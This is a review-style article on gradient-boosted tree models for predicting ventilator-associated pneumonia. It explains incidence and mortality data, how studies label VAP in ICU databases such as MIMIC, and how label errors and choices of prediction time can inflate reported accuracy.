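# Gradient-boosted tree models for predicting ventilator-associated pneumonia: validity, performance in other hospitals and clinical assurance

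## Ventilator-associated pneumonia and what a prediction model is meant to do

Ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) is a lung infection that begins more than 48 hours after clinicians intubate a patient (pass a breathing tube into the windpipe) and start mechanical ventilation. It is the most common infection that patients acquire in intensive care units (ICUs). Since about 2020, many research groups have trained models on hospital records to predict which patients will get it. Gradient-boosted trees are a common method. They add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. Reported accuracy varies a great deal, partly because VAP is hard to diagnose and much more frequent in some units than in others, and partly because researchers use the word "prediction" loosely.

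### How bacteria get past the tube

A mechanical ventilator pushes air, usually enriched with oxygen, through an endotracheal tube into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough unaided. An inflated cuff near the tube's lower end presses against the wall of the windpipe, which stops air from escaping upwards and is also supposed to stop saliva and stomach fluid from running down. The tube also suppresses the cough reflex that would normally clear the airway.

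*How to avoid microaspiration?*, an article on VAP prevention, reports that harmful bacteria settle in the mouth, dental plaque, sinuses and stomach within hours of intubation. Secretions carrying these bacteria pool above the breathing tube's cuff and seep past it, either because the cuff is underinflated or because its material has folds. This seepage is called microaspiration.

Bacteria also grow on the tube, in a film that can break off and drift into the lungs. For *Biofilm communities above and below the cuff of endotracheal tubes*, Einarsson, Das and colleagues (2026) collected the tubes of 64 patients in two Belfast hospitals after extubation. They examined 32 of the tubes by microscopy and found a film on 31. In the 54 patients whose samples allowed a comparison by DNA sequencing, the bacterial communities above and below the cuff did not differ measurably, and the team concluded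 that the cuff is not an effective barrier to microbes. Because the tubes were examined only after removal, the study could not show when the bacteria arrived or by which route. Only seven of the 64 patients were diagnosed with VAP, so a prediction model has to pick out the few patients who will fall ill from the many who carry the same bacteria.

### How often it happens

*Incidence, microbiology, and mortality of ventilation-associated pneumonia in a large Italian cohort* (Colaneri, Montrucchio and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent count, using registry data from 192 Italian ICUs for 2014 to 2023. Of 122,430 patients ventilated for at least 48 hours, 11,978 (9.8%) developed VAP. The rate was 10.5 cases per 1,000 ventilator-days, so roughly one ventilated patient in a hundred developed it on any day. Half of the cases occurred in the first seven days of ventilation, with a steep rise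 between the third and fourth day, and 68% occurred after the first 96 hours.

The reported incidence of ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) varies between studies and countries. *Perpetual observational study of the clinical and microbiological epidemiology of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (Jackson, Hernandez Padilla and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,446 patients in 25 ICUs across 11 European countries and found VAP in 17.1%, or 18.6 cases per 1,000 ventilator-days. Among countries with at least 100 patients in the study, the proportion ranged from 7.6% in Croatia to 29.6% in Romania. *Incidence and risk factors of ventilator-associated pneumonia in the intensive care unit* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 17 studies with 6,222 patients and estimated the incidence at 30%.

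Official national surveillance shows the same spread. *Healthcare-associated infections acquired in intensive care units* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), gives a mean for 2022 of 10.0 cases per 1,000 intubation-days, with 1.9 in Slovakia and 19.5 in France. The Slovak figure is based on only two cases, so the true range is probably narrower. The differences between countries are still too large to be explained by chance, and they reflect patients, prevention and the amount of testing as well as disagreement over what counts as VAP. A model trained where one patient in ten gets VAP may be used in a unit where three in ten do.

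### How many deaths it causes

Many ventilated patients die whether or not they develop VAP. In the Italian registry, 30.0% of patients with VAP died in the ICU, compared with 31.5% of those without it. Colaneri and colleagues attribute the slightly lower crude mortality among patients with VAP mainly to survival bias. Patients have to survive the first days of critical illness to develop VAP, and those who die early are counted among the patients without it. The patients with VAP were also younger, and more of them had been admitted with injuries.

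Attributable mortality is the quantity that matters here, the deaths that would not have happened without the pneumonia. Vacheron, Lepape and colleagues (2022), in *Attributable Mortality of Ventilator-associated Pneumonia Among Patients with COVID-19*, separate two measures that other papers often mix up. If P(D) is the probability of death by a given day, then

attributable mortality = P(D | VAP) − P(D | no VAP)

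attributable fraction = [P(D) − P(D | no VAP)] / P(D)

Attributable mortality is the added risk of death for a patient who gets VAP, and the attributable fraction is the share of all deaths that VAP accounts for. In 64,816 French patients admitted before the pandemic, the team estimated attributable mortality at 3.15% at 90 days and the attributable fraction at 1.22%. The fraction is small because only about one patient in ten got VAP. Adding three percentage points to their risk raises overall mortality by about a third of a point, a small part of the 29% ICU mortality. In patients with COVID-19, who got VAP far more often, the attributable fraction was 9.17%.

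Other estimates are higher. Cohort studies from more than two decades ago suggested an attributable mortality above 25%, according to *Improving Outcomes in Nosocomial Pneumonia*. In *Attributable mortality of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, Melsen, Rovers and colleagues (2013) pooled individual data on 6,284 patients from 24 randomised trials of prevention. They divided the relative reduction in deaths by the relative reduction in VAP and got 13%. By this estimate, a measure that cut VAP by 40% would cut deaths by about 5%. The 13% is a proportion of deaths, so it is not comparable with the French 3.15%, which is a difference between two risks.

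In *Attributable Mortality of Ventilator-associated Pneumonia. Replicating Findings, Revisiting Methods*, Steen, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2021) used records of 2,720 patients in Ghent to estimate that eradicating VAP would lower ICU deaths by a relative 3.6% by day 60 (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.5%). Cruder statistical methods applied to the same patients gave more than 5%. Outside COVID-19, the recent estimates that deal carefully with timing put the share of ICU deaths due to VAP at a few per cent. A prediction tool can at best prevent some cases of VAP, so any effect it has on survival is likely to be small and hard to detect.

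### Longer stays and more antibiotics

Patients with VAP spend longer on the ventilator and in the ICU. Jackson and colleagues found a median ICU stay of 24 days for patients with VAP and 11 days for the rest, and Li and colleagues calculated about seven extra days of ventilation and eight extra days in the ICU. Part of this difference arises because patients who stay longer have more days on which to catch pneumonia. In Jackson's cohort, a median of 6.5 days had passed before the diagnosis. But VAP also seems to slow recovery. In the pooled trials of Melsen and colleagues, the daily chance of leaving the ICU was about a quarter lower after VAP, and longer exposure to the risks of intensive care explained most of the added deaths.

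The other large burden is antibiotic use, and many of the patients treated turn out not to have pneumonia. Fever, thick secretions and a shadow on the chest X-ray have many possible causes in a ventilated patient. *Biomarker-guided antibiotic stewardship in suspected ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAPrapid2)* reports that clinicians confirm a lung infection in 20–60% of suspected cases. Laboratory cultures take time, so doctors usually start with broad-spectrum drugs, which act against many kinds of bacteria, and narrow the treatment later. Across all infections in the ICUs that ECDC monitors, 55% of antibiotic treatment days were empirical, meaning doctors chose the drug before they knew the organism. Overuse exposes patients to side effects and promotes antibiotic resistance.

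### What a prediction is for, and what a wrong one costs

Clinicians hope to use predictions to target prevention and to test for infection earlier. A risk score adds little to measures that staff can take for everybody, such as raising the head of the bed. It could add more to measures that take scarce staff time or carry risks, such as a daily pause in sedation or an early attempt to take the patient off the ventilator. A warning might also prompt staff to send secretions to the laboratory before the patient is plainly ill. With a culture already under way, doctors could start antibiotics sooner in patients who need them and choose narrower ones.

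A false alarm can undo these gains. It may lead to an unnecessary sampling procedure or to broad-spectrum antibiotics for a patient without pneumonia, and it can distract staff from the real cause of the patient's symptoms. A missed case delays treatment, and a low score may falsely reassure staff who would otherwise have investigated further.

The relative importance of these errors depends on how dangerous a short delay in treatment is, and there is little evidence on that. *Immediate vs. culture-initiated antibiotic therapy in suspected non-severe ventilator-associated pneumonia* compared a period when doctors at one centre treated on suspicion with a later period when they waited for a positive culture. Waiting spared over a quarter of the patients unnecessary antibiotics, and deaths and time on the ventilator did not differ significantly. However, the study was small and covered only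 non-severe cases, and its main outcome, the number of antibiotic-free days, did not differ significantly either. It is unclear whether an alarm should trigger immediate antibiotics, at least for patients like these.

### Four tasks under one name

Papers use "VAP prediction" for at least four tasks, which differ in their index time, the moment in a patient's stay when the model makes its prediction or is treated as making it. For example, a patient might be intubated on arrival in the ICU at noon on a Monday and diagnosed with VAP at noon the following Monday.

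- Risk at ICU admission. The model produces one number on the first Monday from age, existing illnesses, the reason for admission and early measurements. Nobody yet knows how long the patient will need the ventilator, and much of the risk depends on that.
- Risk at hour 48 of ventilation. The index time is Wednesday noon, just as VAP becomes possible by definition. Two days of ventilator settings and laboratory results are now available. Patients who have died or come off the ventilator are no longer in the group.
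- A warning 24 to 72 hours before diagnosis. The index time falls between Friday noon and Sunday noon. Researchers find it by counting backwards from the diagnosis, which they can do with old records and which no nurse or doctor can do at the bedside.
- A score updated in real time. The model recalculates the risk every hour, say, from Monday onwards, and has to stay quiet on the many days when nothing is coming as well as respond when something is.

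A static model predicts once, at a fixed point in the stay, while a real-time model updates its prediction repeatedly. A score calculated at admission could help a unit decide where to concentrate prevention, but it is of little use for deciding when to take a sample. A warning two days before diagnosis could help with sampling, provided the model would have run at that time without anyone knowing that a diagnosis would follow. The same accuracy figure therefore means different things in different tasks, and a reader comparing two papers needs to know the index time, when each model makes its prediction, before comparing their accuracy.

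### Where the records come from

Much of this research relies on public databases of anonymised ICU records. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019 in its earlier releases and 2008 to 2022 in later ones, so it shares several years of patients with MIMIC-III. The eICU Collaborative Research Database holds more than 200,000 ICU stays from 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals across the United States.

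The main attraction of these data is open access. In *The effect of ventilator-associated pneumonia on the prognosis of intensive care unit patients*, Luo, Xing and Wang (2021) were able to study 8,182 ventilated people in Boston while working at a hospital in Guangzhou. Open access also means that many apparently separate studies use the same patients and reflect the habits of the same Boston doctors. Hospitals recorded all these data for care and billing, so researchers have to work out afterwards who had VAP.

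### Measuring a prediction

Suppose a model assesses 100 ventilated patients and raises an alarm for 25. Ten of the 100 go on to develop VAP, close to the Italian share.

| | Developed VAP | No VAP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| No alarm | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of VAP cases that the model flags, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of patients without VAP that it does not flag, 72 of 90, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms followed by VAP, 7 of 25, or 28%. The PPV describes how reliable the alarms are for a nurse at the bedside, and it depends heavily on how common VAP is. If 30 of the 100 patients developed VAP, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 21 correct alarms and 14 false ones, a PPV of 60%.

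All three numbers apply to a single alarm threshold. Most models produce a risk between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the risk at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more cases but adds more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with VAP a higher risk than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The patients in the table form 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the patient with VAP has the higher predicted risk in 738 of them, the AUROC is 0.82.

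The AUPRC is the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity as the threshold varies. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with VAP, which is 0.10 in the example. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore respectable here, but would be no better than chance in a group where 30% of patients have VAP. Because the AUPRC is based on PPV, false alarms lower it even when cases are rare, whereas the AUROC can stay high.

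Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model gives 20 patients a risk of about 30%, roughly six of them should develop VAP. If only three do, the predictions for that group are twice as high as they should be. Neither area under the curve can detect this kind of error, because both depend on the order of the patients' predicted risks, and doubling every risk (as long as none passes 100%) leaves that order unchanged.

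## How the studies decide who had pneumonia

Calculating sensitivity, PPV and AUROC requires knowing which patients had VAP, but researchers cannot be certain of this from old hospital records. They apply a label, a rule that marks each past patient as having had VAP or not, and the model learns to predict that label. No test diagnoses VAP with certainty, even at the bedside, so every label is wrong about some patients. Research groups have also chosen very different labels, which explains part of the disagreement between their results.

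### Why no test settles the diagnosis

Doctors look for fever, thick secretions, X-ray shadows, an abnormal white cell count and worse oxygenation, but none of these signs is specific to pneumonia. *Ventilator associated pneumonia and infection control* points out that surgery, injuries and open wounds can raise the temperature and the white cell count, while patients with kidney failure or weakened immunity may have pneumonia without either sign. Fluid from a failing heart, a collapsed section of lung or a bruised lung can all look like pneumonia on an X-ray. The same review cites an autopsy study in which no X-ray sign had an accuracy above 68%. *Diagnosing ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) in UK NHS ICUs* adds bleeding into the lung, blood clots and plugs of mucus to the list of conditions that can look like pneumonia.

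A culture can prove that bacteria are present but not that they are causing an infection, because most intubated patients carry bacteria. Antibiotics given for another reason can also make the culture negative in a patient who does have pneumonia. Examining lung tissue under a microscope is the closest thing to a reference test, but doctors rarely take a biopsy from a ventilated patient, and autopsies provide tissue only from patients who died.

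Doctors have tried to diagnose pneumonia more accurately by combining the signs. The Clinical Pulmonary Infection Score (CPIS) gives up to 12 points for temperature, white cells, secretions, oxygenation, X-ray and culture, and a total above 6 conventionally suggests pneumonia. *Diagnosis of ventilator-associated pneumonia in critically ill adult patients* (Fernando and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of the score and of three ways of taking a culture. The figures below for fever and secretions come from *Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia*, a review of lung ultrasound that quotes a recent systematic review.

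| Sign or test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 66.4% | 53.9% |
| Purulent secretions | 77.0% | 39.0% |
| CPIS above 6 | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| Culture of fluid suctioned through the tube | 75.7% | 67.9% |
| Culture from a protected brush | 61.4% | 76.5% |
| Culture of fluid washed out of the lung | 71.1% | 79.6% |

If 40 of 100 patients with suspected VAP have it, a CPIS above 6 would correctly identify about 30 of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 60. These figures are uncertain, with confidence intervals of 50.6% to 88.5% for the score's sensitivity and 43.9% to 83.3% for its specificity.

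*Diagnosis of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, an earlier systematic review, reports that the original study of the score found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 100%, but in only 28 patients and against an unsuitable reference. Later comparisons with lung tissue gave lower values, with a sensitivity of 72–77% and a specificity of 42–85%. For comparisons with cultures, *A comparison of diagnostic algorithms and clinical parameters to diagnose ventilator-associated pneumonia* includes results showing a sensitivity of 30% in 28 burn patients and 89% in a mixed group of 88 patients.

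Part of this spread comes from differences in the reference standard between studies. *Systematic review of studies investigating ventilator associated pneumonia diagnostics in intensive care* lists a British study that defined VAP as a CPIS above 5 plus a positive culture. It also lists a Chinese study that measured the accuracy of the CPIS against a definition based on X-ray shadows, temperature, white cells, sputum and cultures. The CPIS uses nearly the same criteria, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

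Doctors have to treat patients despite this uncertainty. In PROPHETIC, a prospective study of patients at high risk of pneumonia in US intensive care units, doctors treated 1,464 patients for possible hospital-acquired or ventilator-associated pneumonia. Only 537 (37%) met the study's definition, which required a new X-ray shadow, a respiratory sign, a sign of inflammation and onset in the right period. Some of the other 927 may still have had pneumonia. Of these, 590 lacked the X-ray evidence and 526 did not meet the timing requirement (a patient could miss more than one criterion), but someone whose symptoms began too early may have caught pneumonia outside the hospital. In a European cohort, 150 of 211 treated patients (71%) met the same definition. A label based on treatment alone would therefore include a larger share of patients who did not meet the definition in the US study than in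 the European one.

### The labels in use

Billing codes are the easiest label to extract. In *Predicting ventilator-associated pneumonia with machine learning*, Giang, Calvert and colleagues (2021) counted a patient in MIMIC-III as a case if their record had code 997.31, the code for VAP in the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). Coders work from doctors' notes, so a pneumonia that no doctor named gets no code. The code also has no date, so Giang and colleagues could not work out how far in advance their model predicted VAP.

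The code was also in use only from October 2008, about seven years after the first MIMIC-III admissions, until October 2015, when US hospitals moved to ICD-10 and replaced it with J95.851. Boston patients who had VAP before October 2008 could not receive the code, so they count as patients without VAP. Mao and Mu (2025), in *Association of Hematocrit and Albumin Difference With Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia*, used both codes on MIMIC-IV and added ICD-9 code 495.7, which is for "ventilation" pneumonitis, an allergic lung disease caused by organisms in air-conditioning systems and unrelated to breathing machines. The disease is rare, so the extra code probably added few patients.

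Nurses' chart entries do have a time attached. In *Early prediction of ventilator-associated pneumonia in critical care patients*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) labelled a MIMIC-III patient as a case if the nursing chart recorded pneumonia more than 48 hours after intubation. They found 212 cases and acknowledge that nurses may have failed to recognise or chart others. Their data suggest that nurses missed cases more often in some patient groups than in others. None of the 202 patients admitted with trauma counted as a case, whereas in PROPHETIC trauma carried the highest risk of VAP of any admission diagnosis.

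Several groups identify pneumonia by combining a culture with a new antibiotic, reasoning that doctors who take a sample and start treatment suspected an infection. *An Innovative Deep Learning Approach for Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia (VAP) Prediction* (Agard, Roman and colleagues, 2025) requires a positive respiratory culture and a new antibiotic aimed at respiratory bacteria, started between 72 hours before the sample and 24 hours after it. It dates onset to the sample or the antibiotic, whichever came first. In MIMIC-IV, this rule identified 452 episodes in 404 of 9,849 ventilation sessions longer than 48 hours (4.1%). *Real-time prediction of ventilator-associated pneumonia onset in ICU* (Zappalà, Rovati and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of label on MIMIC-III and found VAP in 16.9% of stays.

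This label wrongly includes a patient with harmless bacteria in the airway who starts an antibiotic for an infection elsewhere. It also misses patients with pneumonia whose cultures are negative, and such patients are common. Among 357 PROPHETIC patients who met the definition of ventilator-associated pneumonia and had test results, laboratories found no bacterial pathogen in 122 (34%).

At a hospital in Tarragona, doctors record the diagnosis and its date in the unit's information system. Berrueta, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Deployment of a Predictive Model for Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia (VAP)*, used these entries and counted 314 cases among 2,714 patients (11.6%). This label reflects everything the doctor knew, including how the patient looked, but it also reflects the doctor's mistakes and habits. The recorded dates can also be wrong. The team excluded 25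 of 339 diagnosed patients because the recorded date fell within the first 48 hours of ventilation, which is too early for VAP by definition. This check doesn't catch a diagnosis entered a day or two late, which shifts the 24, 48 and 72 hours that the team counted back from it.

Other researchers reconstruct the diagnosis from its components. *Enhanced Prediction of Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia in Patients with Traumatic Brain Injury* (Ashrafi, Abdollahi and Pishgar, 2024) required an X-ray finding, a fever or abnormal white cell count, and at least two respiratory signs. The published algorithm does not check when the signs began, so it could count a pneumonia that the patient already had on arrival. The components are harder to judge in children. *Clinical Decision Support System to Detect the Occurrence of Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia* describes the official US criteria for children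 as mainly subjective. It found 77 children with VAP in a unit that ventilated 2,077.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced a more objective definition in 2013 so that hospitals could count complications consistently. Its first tier is a ventilator-associated event, in which a patient who has been stable for two days then needs more ventilator support for two days. The minimum oxygen setting must rise by at least 20 percentage points, or the minimum pressure between breaths by at least 3 cm of water. A computer can apply this tier without anyone reading an X-ray. Further tiers add evidence of infection and then of pneumonia.

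However, surveillance events are a poor substitute for a diagnosis of VAP. Fluid overload or a collapsed lung can trigger an event, and a mild pneumonia may not. *Does VAE surveillance miss VAP cases*, a summary of a meta-analysis, reports a pooled sensitivity and PPV of no more than 50% for every tier, with specificity above 80%. In MIMIC-III, 766 of 6,307 patients ventilated for at least four days (12%) meet the criteria for the first tier. At a PPV of 50% or less, at least half of these patients would not have VAP, even though the 12% share is not far from common estimates of how often VAP occurs.

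Clinicians can also judge each case as it arises, which is the most careful and most expensive approach. For *Early detection of ICU acquired infections*, reviewers assessed every suspected infection prospectively and confirmed 1,197 in 4,444 patients. The study covers all infections acquired in intensive care, so it does not provide a count for VAP alone.

### Four counts from one database

MIMIC-III makes it possible to see how much these choices matter, since four groups drew on the same Boston hospital.

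| Study | Label | Patients or stays included | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | Nurses' chart | 10,431 patients ventilated over 24 hours | 212 | 2.0% |
| Giang | Billing code | 6,126 stays lasting at least 48 hours after intubation | 524 | 8.6% |
| Zappalà | Culture and antibiotic | 3,523 stays with at least 48 hours of ventilation | 595 | 16.9% |
| Ashrafi | X-ray and clinical signs | 836 brain-injured patients ventilated at least 48 hours | 328 | 39.2% |

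The shares differ by a factor of almost 20, but much of this comes from the choice of patients. Liang and colleagues began with 38,515 ventilation sessions, many of them short. Using the same label, their 212 cases are 0.6% of those sessions but 2.0% of the patients they kept. They also report 2 cases per 1,000 ventilator-days, against 23.8 for Zappalà and colleagues. These rates imply roughly 100,000 days of ventilation for Liang and colleagues and about 25,000 for Zappalà and colleagues, so the lower rate must include many days from sessions that Zappalà and colleagues left out.

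The shares found by Giang and Zappalà differ by a factor of two, also mostly because the studies included different patients. The two labels produced similar numbers of cases, 524 and 595, but Giang and colleagues required only that the stay continue for 48 hours after intubation. A patient who came off the ventilator after 12 hours and remained in the unit would qualify, although such a patient can hardly develop VAP. Dividing Giang's 524 coded cases by Zappalà's 3,523 stays would give 14.9%, close to the 16.9% that Zappalà and colleagues report. Liang's 212 cases would still make up only 6.0% of those stays, so the label accounts for a large part of the gap in that study.

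This calculation is rough because each study's exclusions also removed some cases. Similar totals also do not prove that two labels select the same people. The order of the labels can reverse, as it did in MIMIC-IV, where billing codes identified pneumonia in 11.9% of Mao and Mu's patients (361 of 3,021) and the culture rule identified it in 4.1% of Agard and colleagues' patients. Mao and Mu started with 11,494 patients and dropped everyone without a recorded albumin or red-cell measurement, which probably left a sicker group.

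The brain-injury study shows the effect of the label more clearly. Ashrafi and colleagues found 328 cases among brain-injured patients alone, more than the 212 that Liang and colleagues found in the whole database. Brain injury raises the risk of VAP, which could explain a higher rate among these patients, but not a higher count than in the whole database. Either the nurses' charts miss many cases, or the reconstructed diagnosis includes many patients without VAP, or both.

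### How wrong labels distort the scores

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ventilated patients develop VAP. A model flags 70 of them and 180 of the 900 others, so its true sensitivity is 70% and its true PPV is 70 of 250, or 28%. Suppose also that the label misses 40 of the 100 real cases and wrongly marks 30 of the other patients as having VAP. If these errors are unrelated to the model's inputs, the model flags 70% of real cases and 20% of other patients whether their labels are right or wrong.

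| Label | Labelled cases | Of these, flagged | Measured sensitivity | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 70 | 70% | 28% |
| Misses 40 real cases | 60 | 42 | 70% | 17% |
| Adds 30 false cases | 130 | 76 | 58% | 30% |
| Both errors, unrelated to the inputs | 90 | 48 | 53% | 19% |
| Both errors, related to the inputs | 90 | 78 | 87% | 31% |

Pneumonia cases that a study fails to label do not change the measured sensitivity, but they lower the PPV because correct alarms for those patients count as false. Patients wrongly labelled as having pneumonia lower the measured sensitivity, because the model correctly raises no alarm for most of them. With both kinds of error, a model that detects 70% of real cases appears to detect about half.

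The effect of unrelated errors on the AUROC follows from the pairs of patients it compares. If one label in a pair is wrong, the model is comparing two patients of the same true kind, and the result is a coin toss. If both are wrong, the right answer counts as the wrong one. Adding up the pairs gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

where p is the share of labelled cases who really had VAP and q is the share of patients labelled free of VAP who really were. In the example p is 60/90 and q is 870/910, so a true AUROC of 0.82 would measure as 0.70. The 40 missed cases alone would lower it only to 0.81, since they are a small fraction of a large group. The 30 false cases alone would lower it to 0.75. When VAP is uncommon, a few false cases do more damage to the AUROC than a larger number of missed ones.

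The last row of the table shows how label errors can make a model look better than it is. Suppose that doctors order sputum tests when they suspect pneumonia, that tested patients are more likely to be labelled as having it, and that the model uses the number of sputum tests as an input. The model will then tend to flag patients who get the label, whether or not they have pneumonia. If it flags 54 of the 60 correctly labelled cases, 24 of the 30 patients labelled by mistake and only 16 of the 40 cases the label missed, it still flags 70 real cases and 180 other patients, so it is no more useful than before. But its measured sensitivity rises to 87% and its specificity rises from 80% to 81%, which also raises the AUROC.

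Several published studies could have this problem. In Giang and colleagues' data, 95% of coded patients had a sputum test, compared with 47% of the rest, and the number of sputum tests was among the model's most important inputs. In Liang and colleagues' data, 73% of cases were in the medical ICU, compared with 39% of the other patients, and the unit of admission was among the model's top ten inputs. Medical patients may have been at higher risk, or their nurses may have charted pneumonia more diligently, and the model would learn either pattern equally well. A model that predicted surveillance events from ventilator settings would have the same problem, because changes in those settings define the event.

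Temperature, a key predictor in the study by Zappalà and colleagues, is harder to classify. Fever is a sign of pneumonia, but it is also a reason to take a culture and start an antibiotic, which together produce the label. A high AUROC against such a label shows that the model can anticipate what doctors will do, but how well it predicts pneumonia depends on how often the doctors were right.

### Are billing codes specific enough?

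Giang and colleagues acknowledge that billing codes miss cases but argue that codes for hospital infections are highly specific, so patients with a VAP code probably did have VAP. If so, p would be close to 1 and unrelated errors would lower the AUROC only a little. The sputum figures partly support this, since staff had at least investigated nearly all the coded patients. However, the title of one of the two studies that Giang and colleagues cite for this claim, by Stevenson and colleagues in 2008, describes coding data as "poor indicators of health care-associated infections".

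Specificity can be high even when many of the codes are wrong, because patients without VAP are so numerous. Specificities of 95%, 97% and 99% could all be called "quite high", but the share of mistaken codes in the training data would be very different. Suppose 10% of the 6,126 patients, or 613, really had VAP. At a specificity of 99%, about 55 of the other 5,513 would carry the code by mistake, roughly one in ten of the 524 coded cases. At 97%, there would be 165 mistaken codes, almost a third of the coded cases. At 95%, there would be 276, more than half.

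The argument therefore holds only if specificity is close to 99%, and Giang and colleagues don't report the specificity of the codes at their own hospital. The argument also doesn't account for missed cases. Among patients without the code, 2,644 had a sputum test, five times the number of coded cases, and some of them may well have had VAP. MIMIC-III includes clinical notes, so doctors could check the codes against them. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen coded patients would let them estimate the share with real VAP to within about six or seven percentage points, though they would still be relying on the same imperfect signs.

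## When the prediction is made and what the model is allowed to see

Besides labelling which patients had VAP, researchers must decide at which hour of the stay the model makes its prediction and which earlier records it can use. These choices can raise the AUROC substantially without making the model more useful at the bedside.

### One patient's timeline

In the earlier example, doctors intubate a patient at noon on a Monday and diagnose VAP at noon the following Monday, 168 hours later. If a model runs at noon on the Saturday in between, that is its index time. The model uses records from an observation window before the index time, and a prediction of VAP is correct if VAP occurs within a prediction window afterwards.

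| Time | Hours since intubation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | 0 | Intubation |
| Wednesday noon | 48 | VAP becomes possible by definition |
| Friday noon to Saturday noon | 96–120 | Observation window |
| Saturday noon | 120 | Index time |
| Saturday noon to Monday noon | 120–168 | Prediction window |
| Monday noon | 168 | Diagnosis |

With these settings the patient counts as a case. If the model ran at noon on Friday, its 48-hour prediction window would close on Sunday and the same patient would count as free of VAP. Other studies set no end to the window. Giang and colleagues, for example, fixed the index time of one set of models at hour 48 and used the previous 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours of data to predict whether VAP would develop at any later point in the stay.

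Some papers leave the index time unclear. Liang and colleagues describe detection 24 hours before diagnosis in their abstract, but their stated aim is prediction 24 hours after intubation. For the patient in the table, the prediction would be made at noon on Sunday under the first description and at noon on Tuesday, five days earlier, under the second.

### An index time for patients who never get VAP

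A model that runs at hour 48 makes its prediction at the same point for every patient. When a model is instead set to run 24 hours before diagnosis, the researchers have to invent an index time for most patients, because they never have a diagnosis to count back from.

Suppose a second patient goes on the ventilator on the same Monday, never gets VAP, and comes off it at noon on Wednesday of the following week. The researchers could choose the two patients' index times in several ways.

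| Rule | Patient with VAP | Patient without VAP |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours before diagnosis, or before the end of ventilation | Sunday, hour 144 | Second Tuesday, hour 192 |
| Same time since intubation for both | Sunday, hour 144 | Sunday, hour 144 |
| Hour 48 for everyone | First Wednesday | First Wednesday |
| Every day on the ventilator | Every noon from the first Wednesday | Every noon from the first Wednesday |

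The rule in the top row compares a patient who is falling ill with one who is about to breathe without a ventilator. A model can tell them apart by detecting signs of recovery, even if it has learned nothing about pneumonia.

The AUROC can depend heavily on when patients without VAP are assessed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a rule flags every patient who still needs a lot of help from the ventilator. It flags 90% of patients with VAP a day before diagnosis, and 40% of patients without VAP a day before they come off the ventilator. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.75. If the patients without VAP are instead assessed on an ordinary day in the middle of their stay, the rule might flag 85% of them. The specificity then falls to 15% and the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance.

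The problem also affects predictions of other conditions. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, warned about setting the prediction time relative to the outcome when training models on hospital records. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, describe a related flaw, temporal bias, in studies that start from people with and without a disease and look back at their records. It arises when data from the study period do not resemble the data clinicians have while they are still working towards a diagnosis. The model then gives too much weight to what happens close to the outcome.

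### The Tarragona study

Berrueta and colleagues report one of the highest AUROCs for VAP, 0.90, and their method of choosing index times is in the top row of the table. They used 2014 to 2024 records from a 28-bed general ICU. The unit's information system stores monitor and ventilator readings every two minutes, and staff add what the machines cannot measure, such as the appearance of secretions. Of 4,394 ventilated patients, the team excluded 1,560 who spent less than 48 hours on the ventilator and 95 who spent less than 72 hours in the unit. After the team removed the misdated diagnoses, 2,714 patients remained, 314 of them with VAP.

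The team trained three models with XGBoost, a common implementation of gradient-boosted trees, to predict VAP 24, 48 and 72 hours before the event. It fitted them on 80% of the patients, after randomly discarding most of those without VAP to make the two groups similar in size. The test set, the remaining 20%, kept the natural proportions, with 63 VAP cases among 543 patients.

| Model | Inputs | AUROC | Sensitivity |
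|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 11 | 0.90 | 83% |
| 48 hours | 10 | 0.77 | 76% |
| 72 hours | 13 | 0.75 | 73% |

The "event", or day zero, was the doctor's diagnosis for patients with VAP and the last day on the ventilator for everyone else. The two groups were in very different states during the 24 hours before day zero.

| In the 24 hours before day zero | VAP | No VAP |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the inhaled air (FiO2), median | 45% | 31% |
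| Highest pressure between breaths (PEEP), median | 10 cm of water | 6.7 cm of water |
| C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, median | 21.7 mg/dL | 9.0 mg/dL |
| Highest temperature, median | 37.8 °C | 37.0 °C |
| Purulent secretions | 89.5% of patients | 63.8% of patients |

Room air is 21% oxygen, so a patient on 31% needs only a little extra. In a quarter of the patients without VAP, the lowest pressure between breaths (PEEP) was 1.6 cm of water or less, which would fit a trial of breathing without support before staff remove the tube. Pneumonia raises the need for oxygen and pressure, while recovery from almost any illness lowers it, and detecting either improves the model's measured performance. The highest PEEP was among the five most influential inputs of the 24-hour model, along with temperature, purulent secretions, breathing rate and C-reactive protein.

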